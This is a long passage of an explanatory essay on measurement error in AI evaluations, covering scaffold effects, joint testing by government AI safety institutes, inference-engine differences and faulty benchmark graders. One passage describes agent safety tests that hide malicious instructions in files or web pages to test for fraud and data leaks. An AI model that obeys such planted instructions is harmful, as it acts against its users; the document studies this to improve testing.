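Kapoor and colleagues did this on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct, one of the two scaffolds, works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software. Here are the results for two of the models:

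| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 38.4% |

GPT-5 would lead Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.6 points if the evaluator used only SeeAct, but trail it by 8 with only Browser-Use. If each developer chose its model's better scaffold, GPT-5 would lead by 2.3 points, and if the evaluator averaged over the scaffolds, Claude would lead by about 1. None of these figures is the single true difference between the models.

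The four scores also show how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Switching from Browser-Use to SeeAct raises GPT-5's score by 10.3 points and lowers Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.3. The difference between these effects, 13.6 points, is called the interaction. If it were zero, the gap between the models' scores would be the same in both scaffolds.

Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once because of the cost, so chance could explain part of this. If we treat the four scores as independent samples of 300 tasks, the 13.6-point interaction has a standard error of about 5.6 points, which puts it about 2.4 standard errors from zero. GPT-5's lead in SeeAct is much less certain, at 1.4 standard errors.

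Results for the other models make the interaction more convincing. Both Claude models did better in Browser-Use, with or without extended reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues add that OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. GPT-5, o3 and both settings of o4-mini did so by 10 to 13 points, but GPT-4.1, an exception missing from their summary, scored 36.3% in Browser-Use and 30.3% in SeeAct.

A similar reversal seems to have occurred on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, almost 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Fable's 97.72% probably also comes from an adapter, and if so, each model leads in one of the two setups.

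Testing every model with every scaffold is expensive. The four runs in the table above cost about $2,700, including $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. Running only 60 of the 300 tasks would cut the cost to about a fifth, but it would raise the standard error of the interaction to about 12.5 points, which is too large to detect a 13.6-point interaction reliably.

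## Three government institutes test the same model

When one team runs every combination of model and scaffold, an error in its harness can affect all the results. Chemists look for this kind of error by sending the same material to several laboratories. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore took a similar approach by testing the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results as a pilot for later joint tests. The pilot used tests on which the best models already scored near the maximum, because the aim was to learn how to test together.

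### A parser and a length limit

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems with a test set of 1,319. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test and 94.8% in the UK institute's, but only 89.9% in the Singapore institute's, even though Singapore used the same eight examples as the US.

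The institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to output parsing (how the harness picks the final answer out of the model's text) and token limits (how much the model can write before the harness cuts it off). After the institutes aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. It gained about 83 correct answers, which left it about three correct answers behind the US.

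Either setting can cause a correct solution to be scored as wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many pens a shop sold, and the model ends with "72 pens, or 6 boxes of 12". A parser that takes the last number records 12. If the harness cuts the text off halfway through the working, the parser may record a subtotal or find nothing.

A do-nothing agent would have scored zero in a harness with these faults, as it should. GSM8K's own worked solutions might well have passed, because they are short and end in a standard format. Both controls could have passed while the harness lost more than 6% of the model's correct answers. A set of long, untidy solutions like the ones models write would work better as a known positive. Singapore could also have found the problem alone, by counting the answers that reached the token limit or that the parser could not extract, but the other institutes' scores gave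 it a reason to look.

### What ± 0.6 means

The UK and US reported their scores as 94.8 ± 0.6 and 96.4 ± 0.5 without defining the ±. The number of questions makes it possible to check. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n):

UK: √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.61 points

US: √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51 points

Both match the published figures. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, so the ± almost certainly means one standard error. The remaining gap between the two institutes is then

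(96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 1.6 / 0.78 ≈ 2.0 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 comparisons, so the result is borderline. But this formula assumes that each institute drew its own questions, and they used the same ones. The UK run missed about 69 questions and the US run about 48. If the runs had no misses in common, they disagreed on 117 questions, and a split of 69 to 48 is still about two standard deviations from even. If all 48 of the US run's misses were among the UK's 69, the runs disagreed on only 21 questions and the US run got all of them right, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, since a model tends to miss the same hard questions each time.

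So the gap is small but more likely to be real than the simple calculation suggests. The UK apparently used a different set of eight examples, which could explain the gap. A question-by-question comparison of the logs would show how many misses the two runs shared.

### Different prompts on SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 gives a model a passage and a question about it, and for some questions the passage contains no answer. The three institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this test:

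| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the correct answer) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). If the correct answer is "1789" and the model writes "It happened in 1789", recall is 1, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. A prompt that asks for the shortest answer can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading. The US institute had spent extra time optimising its prompt for this test.

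The US and UK scores on SQuAD 2.0 differ by 9.4 points, or about 19 standard errors, so the gap is certainly not chance. It isn't evidence of a fault, because the institutes measured different things on purpose, like one laboratory reporting oxygen demand after five days and another after ten. On GSM8K they had meant to follow much the same procedure, so a difference of several points showed that a harness was doing something unintended.

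But different procedures can also hide faults. If Singapore's harness had lost six points to a parsing error on SQuAD 2.0, its score would still have looked like the result of a different prompt. The three scores also don't show which feature of the US prompt helped, because it differed from the UK prompt in both reasoning and instructions. Each institute would have to run all three prompts to separate these effects. Differences between one institute's scores on the three prompts would then show the effect of the procedure, and differences between institutes on the same prompt would point to a fault or chance.

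### Dividing up the agent tests

By July 2025 the network had completed two more exercises, the second on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), which the network published under its new name, the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the aim as improving test methods rather than ranking models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the agent tests in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

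One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, some included a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle. Singapore ran the main tests for every language, so a fault in its harness would have affected all nine. Other countries translated the tasks and judged the agents' records.

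Two models also judged the records. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that people disagreed with one judge about 23% of the time on average (15% to 36% across languages) and with the other about 28% of the time (23% to 41%). In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Some judges passed the agent because it hadn't finished the task, although people failed it for starting. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Chinese.

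The human labels depended partly on who did the labelling. Annotators disagreed about whether sending personal data to a doctor is safe, and some marked cases "not applicable" more readily than others. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for English, but for most languages a single country did the labelling. A high rate of disagreement in Telugu could therefore come from weak judges, a poor translation or strict annotators in Canada. Having two countries label the same Telugu records would help to distinguish these causes.

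The calculation also seems to have varied. In the appendix on Chinese, the better judge's disagreement rates are 34% for fraud and 52% for leaks. The two groups of tasks are about the same size, so these rates can't average 36% or less. According to the appendix, some of the disagreement comes from cases that people marked "not applicable", which the main calculation leaves out.

### Broken machines in the cybersecurity strand

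In the other strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia first each ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, to make sure their setups were consistent. They then divided the work, and each varied different settings.

Dividing the settings saves money, but it can confuse the effect of a setting with the effect of an institute. If one institute tests all the high temperatures (a setting that makes a model's output more random) and its copy of the model performs slightly worse, high temperatures will appear to lower scores. Each institute can guard against this by comparing its variations only with its own baseline. Seah and colleagues report the baselines by model and benchmark, not by institute, so readers can't see how closely the three institutes' baselines agreed.

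Prompt variations had less effect on InterCode than on SQuAD 2.0. The stronger model averaged 67.5% with the ordinary prompt, 62.0% with extra instructions on reasoning, and 62.8% with step-by-step instructions and an example. The weaker model scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same prompts. A statistical model of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt overall, and the results show only that the extra instructions didn't help.

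The token limit also mattered less than it had in the pilot. The stronger model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly raised its score. Frequent cut-offs are a warning that the limit may be preventing correct answers, and a rerun with a higher limit shows whether it is.

Faults in the test machines were potentially more serious. The institutes searched the InterCode records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found them in 13% of the stronger model's failed attempts and 40% of the weaker model's. Task 7 required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and each model failed all ten attempts. The instructions for Task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

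As a rough upper limit, if every affected attempt had otherwise passed, the stronger model's score would rise by about 4 points, from 67.5% to 72%, and the weaker model's by about 17 points, from 56.5% to 74%, which would reverse their order. (The scores come from runs at a slightly higher temperature than the ones in the search.) The true effect is probably much smaller, although nobody can confirm this from the totals. Seah and colleagues believe that the tasks were still solvable by other routes, and an agent that is already stuck tries more things and so meets more errors.

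The institutes found the wrong file name by reading records. Comparing their results could not have exposed it, because they all used the same task.

An error in the report spread in a similar way. Its detailed results show the stronger model getting worse at high temperatures while the weaker one hardly changed, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI's summary repeats the swapped version, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

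### Two institutes build their own harnesses

Singapore and South Korea later came much closer to a true parallel measurement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios in which an agent could leak private data. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios, the three models and the scoring criteria, but each built its own harness. Each ran every model ten times on every scenario.

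These are the results for the six scenarios that Singapore had designed:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs | Correct and safe, Singapore's runs | Correct and safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

The institutes agreed well on models A and C, but model B ranked first for correctness in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. Its score was 23 points lower in Korea's runs, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. Both institutes found B by far the safest model, with safe behaviour in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

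On the six Korean scenarios, most of the disagreement comes from Singapore leaving out 17 of its 180 runs because they reached a limit before finishing, while Korea left out none. Model B was correct and safe in 36.4% of the runs Singapore counted and 31.7% of Korea's. If Singapore's unfinished runs count as failures, its figure falls to 33.3%, and the two institutes' results are within 2 percentage points of each other on all three models.

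The gap for model B on Singapore's scenarios remains unexplained, but the simulated user, played by another model, may have caused it. In Singapore's harness, the user and the agent took turns automatically, but in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. A model that rarely called the tool would have missed details it needed. The institutes could test this by moving Korea's user tool into Singapore's harness and changing nothing else. Baek and colleagues see the variation as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software.

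The two institutes' tests were not fully independent, because the same model simulated the user and graded the records for both. Any bias in its grading would appear in both sets of scores. People checked a 10% sample.

### What proficiency testing would add

The exercises so far combine several kinds of comparison:

| Exercise | What the institutes did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, GSM8K | Three ran much the same procedure | Parallel measurement |
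| Pilot, SQuAD 2.0 | Three used different prompts | Comparison of procedures |
| Agents, fraud and leaks | Singapore ran the main tests, others translated and labelled | Divided labour |
| Agents, hacking baselines | Three ran the same tasks and settings | Parallel measurement |
| Agents, hacking variations | Each changed different settings | Divided labour |
| Singapore and Korea | Two ran the same scenarios in separate harnesses | Parallel measurement |

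None of them was a proficiency test, the chemists' formal check on a laboratory's performance. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the usual format. An organiser distributes samples of one material, the laboratories analyse them independently, and the organiser compares each result with an assigned value. The *CPT Statistical Manual* (2019), from the Australian government provider Chemical Proficiency Testing, also covers how to check that the samples are alike and how to set the standard deviation for scoring.

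In such a test, Singapore's result would have stayed at 89.9%. The pilot's institutes corrected their work after seeing one another's scores, which helps find bugs but gives a poor measure of how often an institute makes them. It can also miss errors in scores that look right. Once Singapore had reached 96.2%, there was less reason to keep looking, and if a fault had raised the US score, Singapore would have been correcting its work to match an inflated number.

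A rule for outliers needs care when so few institutes take part. The first three GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4. If the organiser used these as the assigned value and the standard deviation for scoring, Singapore's z-score would be

(89.9 − 93.7) / 3.4 ≈ −1.1

which counts as satisfactory. This would have happened however bad the score was, because a result far from the others also inflates the standard deviation. With n participants, a z-score calculated this way can never exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.15 for three. For the network's ten members it is 2.85, still below the usual action limit of 3.

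The remedy is to fix the standard deviation in advance and use a central value that one bad result can't move much. With a standard deviation of 1 point and the median of 94.8 as the assigned value, Singapore's z-score is −4.9. ISO (2022), the standard for these calculations, covers such robust methods, the removal of blunders, and several ways to find the assigned value, including formulation, in which the organiser prepares a material with a known content.

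Evaluators could also use formulation. The organiser would write a small program that stands in for a model and replays stored answers, exactly 1,000 of them correct, in the lengths and formats that real models produce. The program would also stop at whatever token limit the harness set. Every institute should then report 1,000 correct answers, and an institute whose harness cut off long solutions or misread answers would report fewer. This would test the harness and parser without relying on other institutes' results.

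Chemists usually let participants choose their own methods, since the amount of copper in a sample doesn't depend on how it is measured. But a model's SQuAD 2.0 score depends on the prompt, so a proficiency test based on it would have to specify one; otherwise, the test would compare methods. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* treats such studies separately and warns that their reports may give no information about how well a participant performed.

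### One open model on many hosts

In a proficiency test, every participant must also receive the same material. With an open model, participants can check this by verifying that their copies of the file are identical. But a model of 405 billion parameters needs expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a hosting company to run it. They see only the answers the company returns and can't check the file themselves.

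Even identical model files can give different scores. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models with several inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and had each model always pick its most likely next token. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% with the reference engine, between 84.2% and 84.5% with three of the others, and 74.3% with Ollama. A small DeepSeek model's scores ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, while Qwen3 30B's were almost identical across engines.

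The score with Ollama was 74.3% in all twelve repeats, so an evaluator who used only that engine would have seen perfect repeatability and a score 10 points below the reference. In a joint exercise, the low score would have looked much like Singapore's parsing problem, and the institutes could have searched their own code for a fault that was in the engine. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to speed optimisations and to the engines' default settings for choosing tokens. Changing the engine usually didn't alter the ranking of the models, except when their scores were close.

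Commercial hosts can also run the same model differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offer different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) for the same model. *compar:IA* (2026), from the French government's model-comparison site, warns that some hosts may serve copies that use less precise numbers without disclosing it. In *Token Arena* (2026), 19 services running the same OpenAI open model differed by up to 9.5 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems. The set has only 30 problems, so chance could account for much of that range unless each service attempted them many times.

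A hosted model can differ from a reference copy without being defective. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of Llama 3.1 8B from four hosts with that of a trusted copy. Groq's output was close to the trusted copy's, while output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Those three might have been serving a degraded model, or only using a different template to format the conversation.

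The developers of the open Kimi models now publish something close to a proficiency test for hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of tests and gives the scores of the company's own service, such as 98.4% on the 2025 AIME. A host runs the same tests and compares its scores with Kimi's. Kimi found widespread differences between other hosts and its own service, and many of the odd scores that users had reported came from wrong settings for randomness. The assigned values come from one laboratory, which also sells a competing service, but they are a reasonable choice for checking whether a host runs the model as its developer intended.

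### The network's advice on degraded models

*Best Practice*, the 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record which provider served the model and any known details of how it was served. It notes that reduced precision, bugs in the engine, wrong templates and changes by the provider can degrade a model, and that total scores may not reveal these problems. Evaluators should therefore run a small exploratory set of questions, check that the results roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigate large discrepancies.

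The weak point is the size of that set, for which the guidance suggests two to five questions. Five questions can expose a broken template that produces gibberish, but not a loss of 10 points. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B that scores 84% and one that scores 74% would each most likely get four or five out of five right. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, as in Currie's detection limit, an evaluator needs

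n = [1.645 × (√(0.84 × 0.16) + √(0.74 × 0.26)) / 0.10]² ≈ 176 questions

That still costs little compared with most agent tests. The questions also have to resemble the real evaluation, because a model whose host shortens its context window will do well on school mathematics but fail on long documents.

In a joint exercise, one institute could run such a check on every host before the others begin, much as the organiser of a proficiency test measures several bottles from the batch. If all the institutes used a single host, they would be testing the same material, but they would also share any defect in it.

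### When everyone uses the same faulty harness

The guidance also recommends shared evaluation software, such as Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore, because it reduces the errors people make when they write their own. This is sensible advice for any single evaluation, but it weakens a comparison between institutes. Write each institute's score as

score = true value + shared error + own error + chance

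The spread between institutes depends only on the last two terms, so it can't reveal a shared error, however many institutes take part.

If all three institutes had used Singapore's original parser and token limit, they would probably have agreed on a score near 90%, and nobody would have had a reason to read the logs. A fourth institute with a correct harness would have reported 96% and appeared to be wrong, as a laboratory with clean blanks once did when all the others had contaminated their lead samples.

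The agent tests carried this risk because the institutes all used CAISI's agents and its implementation of Cybench. Their baseline runs could show that the software behaved the same way in London, Brussels and Australia, but not that it scored the tasks correctly.

Separate harnesses avoid this but make differences in scores harder to explain. Singapore and Korea had a 23-point gap that they couldn't easily attribute to any one cause, because so many details differed at once. As a workable compromise, most participants could share a harness while one or two write their own from the same description of the test. If the scores differ, the institutes can swap the parser, the user simulator and the host one at a time until the gap closes. Even then, people who work from the same description will repeat any mistake in it, just as every institute would have repeated the wrong file name in Task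 79.

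## Wrong answer keys and tests that reject correct work

The wrong file name in Task 79 lowered scores. A blank would not have caught the error, because a do-nothing agent fails that task whether or not other agents can pass it. To find errors that lower scores, an evaluator needs to run the tests on work that is known to be correct.

Graders can also err in both directions at once. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, r the share of its correct solutions that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong solutions that the grader accepts. Then

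score = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 85% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The agent's score is 51% + 8% = 59%, close to the true 60%, even though the grader misjudges 17 tasks in every 100. An agent that solves 90% of the tasks would score 78.5%, so a 30-point difference in ability shows up as less than 20 points. Running a do-nothing agent measures how often the grader accepts empty work, but not how often it accepts plausible mistakes.

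### Correct repairs that failed SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Models had been trained on some of the bugs and fixes, and many of the tests rejected correct repairs.

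OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

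One faulty task asks the model to make a tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer chose but the description doesn't mention. A working repair that names its function differently fails with an import error. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

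Running a do-nothing agent and a reference solution would not have revealed these faults. Every SWE-bench task has tests that fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the original fix, so both controls give the expected result. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines, which helps exclude broken installations. But running the original fix can't show whether a differently written repair would pass.

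The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The tests for those tasks are less likely to reject correct work, since o3 kept passing them, but they could still accept wrong work, and an audit that starts from failures won't find that.

Some models still passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1. Such tasks work a little like deliberately impossible tasks used as field blanks, because a pass suggests that the model had been trained on the fix.

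OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient.

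That leaves about 25% of the tasks with some other main fault, such as an overly strict test or an incomplete description. An agent that works only from the descriptions should struggle to score much above 75%. In Jain's test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could look up the original fixes and 73.0% in the stricter harness. The second score may be close to 75% partly by luck, since an agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But the match suggests that some of the looked-up fixes helped by showing the agent what the hidden tests required.

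Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but no labels for individual tasks. Without the labels, other evaluators can't remove the faulty tasks or check OpenAI's judgments.

### Wrong repairs that passed

Incomplete tests cause the opposite error by accepting incorrect work. *UTBoost* (2025) used automatically generated tests to recheck repairs that had already passed. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and showed that 92 of 584 passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) were wrong. According to Zhu and colleagues, such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

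A single leading agent passes several hundred of the 500 tasks, so those 584 repairs can't include every pass on the leaderboard, and 15.7% isn't the error rate of a typical score. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that UTBoost's tests changed scores by an average of only 0.70 points. The tougher SWE-ABS tests covered 251 of the 500 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 14.56 points. The agent TRAE fell from first place to fifth.

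Tougher tests can also reject correct work, as the pylint tests did, so some of the 14.56 points may be new grading errors. Running correct repairs by several authors through the new tests could show whether they are.

A project may reject a repair even if it passes good tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also care about style and upkeep, so a rejection doesn't always mean the repair was wrong.

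KernelBench's problem was its test inputs. The common function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always outputs zero passes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that inadequate inputs inflated KernelBench's correctness scores by 31 percentage points.

### Websites that changed after the tests were written

A test that was sound when written can also break later. Some OSWorld tasks ask an agent to use the Chrome browser on live websites. The grader finds the relevant part of a page by its selector, a label or pattern in the page's code. If the site's owners change that code, the grader finds nothing and fails an agent that did the task correctly.

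Zhu and colleagues found broken selectors in 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and put the resulting underestimate at 28%. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure appears to be the loss for an agent that would otherwise have passed all 13, and an agent that would have passed fewer would lose less.

A reference solution would have passed when these tasks were new and failed after the websites changed. Evaluators therefore need to rerun it before each round of testing, as chemists run controls with every batch of samples. Zhu and colleagues also recommend freezing the test environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing.

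### Sixty-three wrong keys in MMLU

In a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to compare letters, so most of the risk lies in the answer key. MMLU is a widely used set of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. One question asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the key gives the destruction of the ozone layer instead of the correct answer, a drop in animal food.

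Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for such errors by giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) summarises their work, released on December 1. They picked out the 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer but it differed from the key's. The key was wrong on 63, and six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Experts chose a different option on one of the other two, and the last had no fully correct option.

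Yue and Vance chose the 69 questions because they looked suspicious, so the 63 wrong keys among them (91%) don't give MMLU's error rate. A chemist who tested only bottles with visible dirt would also find most of them contaminated. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the 5,406 questions.

That 1.2% is too low, because unanimous disagreement misses many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of them (40%). If the method finds 40% of all wrong keys, and the review covered the same questions, the total would be about

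63 / 0.40 ≈ 158, or 2.9% of the questions

The true number may be higher, since experts and models are probably both more likely to miss subtle errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced the expert review, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, but that figure also includes faults such as missing context.

Correcting the 63 keys can't change the ranking of the 12 models, because they all gave the same answers to those questions. Each would gain 61 correct answers, or 1.1 points. Only wrong keys on questions where the models disagreed could affect the comparison, and this method can't find those.

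### Physics answers first marked wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

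Older physics benchmarks had more errors of this kind. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Of the 98 questions with rejected answers, it attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, four to errors in the grading and eight to errors by the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%.

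Removing questions that a model failed raises its score, even if some of the questions were sound. Repairing them gives a fairer test, because the model can still get the corrected version wrong. On another set, CMT-Benchmark, the auditors found errors in 30 of 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

### A reference solution as a spike

A reference solution serves an evaluator as a spike serves a chemist. Running it can reveal a missing file, a broken installation or a grader that rejects everything. Even when chemists recover all of a spike, they may have lost some of the analyte already in the sample, because the two can behave differently.

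Suppose a soil sample contains 100 ng of copper, 40 ng of it inside mineral grains that the acid doesn't dissolve. The instrument reads 60 ng. The chemist adds 50 ng of dissolved copper to another portion, and the reading rises to 110 ng. Recovery of the added copper is 100%, but the method has missed 40% of the soil's own copper.

The original pylint fix is like the dissolved copper. It passes the tests easily because both reflect the same programmer's choices, while an equally good repair with a different function name fails. Chandra and colleagues found a milder case in two physics problems that left some conventions unstated. Their answer key now accepts every convention that appeared in their runs, but a future model could use another valid one and be marked wrong.

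A better control would use several solutions written by people who had seen only the task description. In the pylint task, probably none of them would have chosen the name get_annotation. The evaluator also needs several plausible wrong solutions, such as one that handles only the example in the bug report. Good candidates would be repairs that passed the old SWE-bench tests but that people later confirmed were wrong.

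Trying a few correct solutions on a test reliably reveals only serious faults in it. If the test rejects half of all correct repairs, three independent correct repairs will all pass one time in eight. If it rejects a fifth, all three will pass about half the time, and the evaluator would need 14 correct repairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fail.

Paying programmers to write 14 repairs for each of 500 tasks would be very expensive. Models could write them cheaply, but their repairs wouldn't be fully independent. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce one of the original fixes almost exactly from a hint about the task, and a reproduced fix would pass the tests this control is meant to check. The evaluator could pay programmers only for tasks that strong models keep failing and use models for the rest.

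### How accurate automated audits are

AI models can also read a benchmark and look for faults in it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built a tool for this, Auto Benchmark Audit, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). One agent gathers each task's files, and another checks them for unclear instructions, unsuitable environments and faulty grading. Without records of earlier runs, which it can also use, the tool reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment.

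*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses a model to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions called for drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader searched for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Nobody had listed the faults independently, so this result doesn't show how many BenchGuard missed.

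A Stanford team uses statistics to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then assesses these questions, and people review the suspicious ones. The team found one grader that accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars". Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after corrections to one benchmark.

These are the results of comparing such methods with faults that people had found or confirmed:

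| Method | Known faults | Known faults it found | Its findings that people had confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers fixed | 14 (67%) | 58% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 24 that experts corrected in BixBench, a biology benchmark | 15 (63%) | 50% |
| BenchGuard, best single model | The same 24 | 13 (54%) | 39% |
| BenchGuard, five models combined | The same 24 | 20 (83%) | Not given |
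| Unanimous disagreement, MMLU | 85 keys from the expert review | 34 (40%) | 91% |
| Stanford's method, nine benchmarks | Not given | Not given | 84% |

Some of the low figures in the last column are partly due to incomplete lists. Auto Benchmark Audit also reported faults in 11 Terminal-Bench tasks that weren't on the maintainers' list, and when its developers checked 11 of those findings by hand, eight were correct. On BixBench, all five BenchGuard models detected a fault the experts had missed, in which a reference program discarded two samples although the instructions didn't mention doing so.

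A tool that misses a third of the known faults can't show that a benchmark is clean, and one whose findings are often wrong shouldn't delete tasks on its own. Both can still help people decide which tasks to read first. BenchGuard's audit of 50 BixBench tasks with five models cost less than $15. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and reviewing the ones that didn't match the experts' corrections took less than an hour.

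The 25.7% is also an uncertain estimate of the share of faulty tasks. The tool misses some faults and reports some false ones, and the Terminal-Bench comparison used records of earlier runs, which the large survey did not use.

### When models help to correct the key

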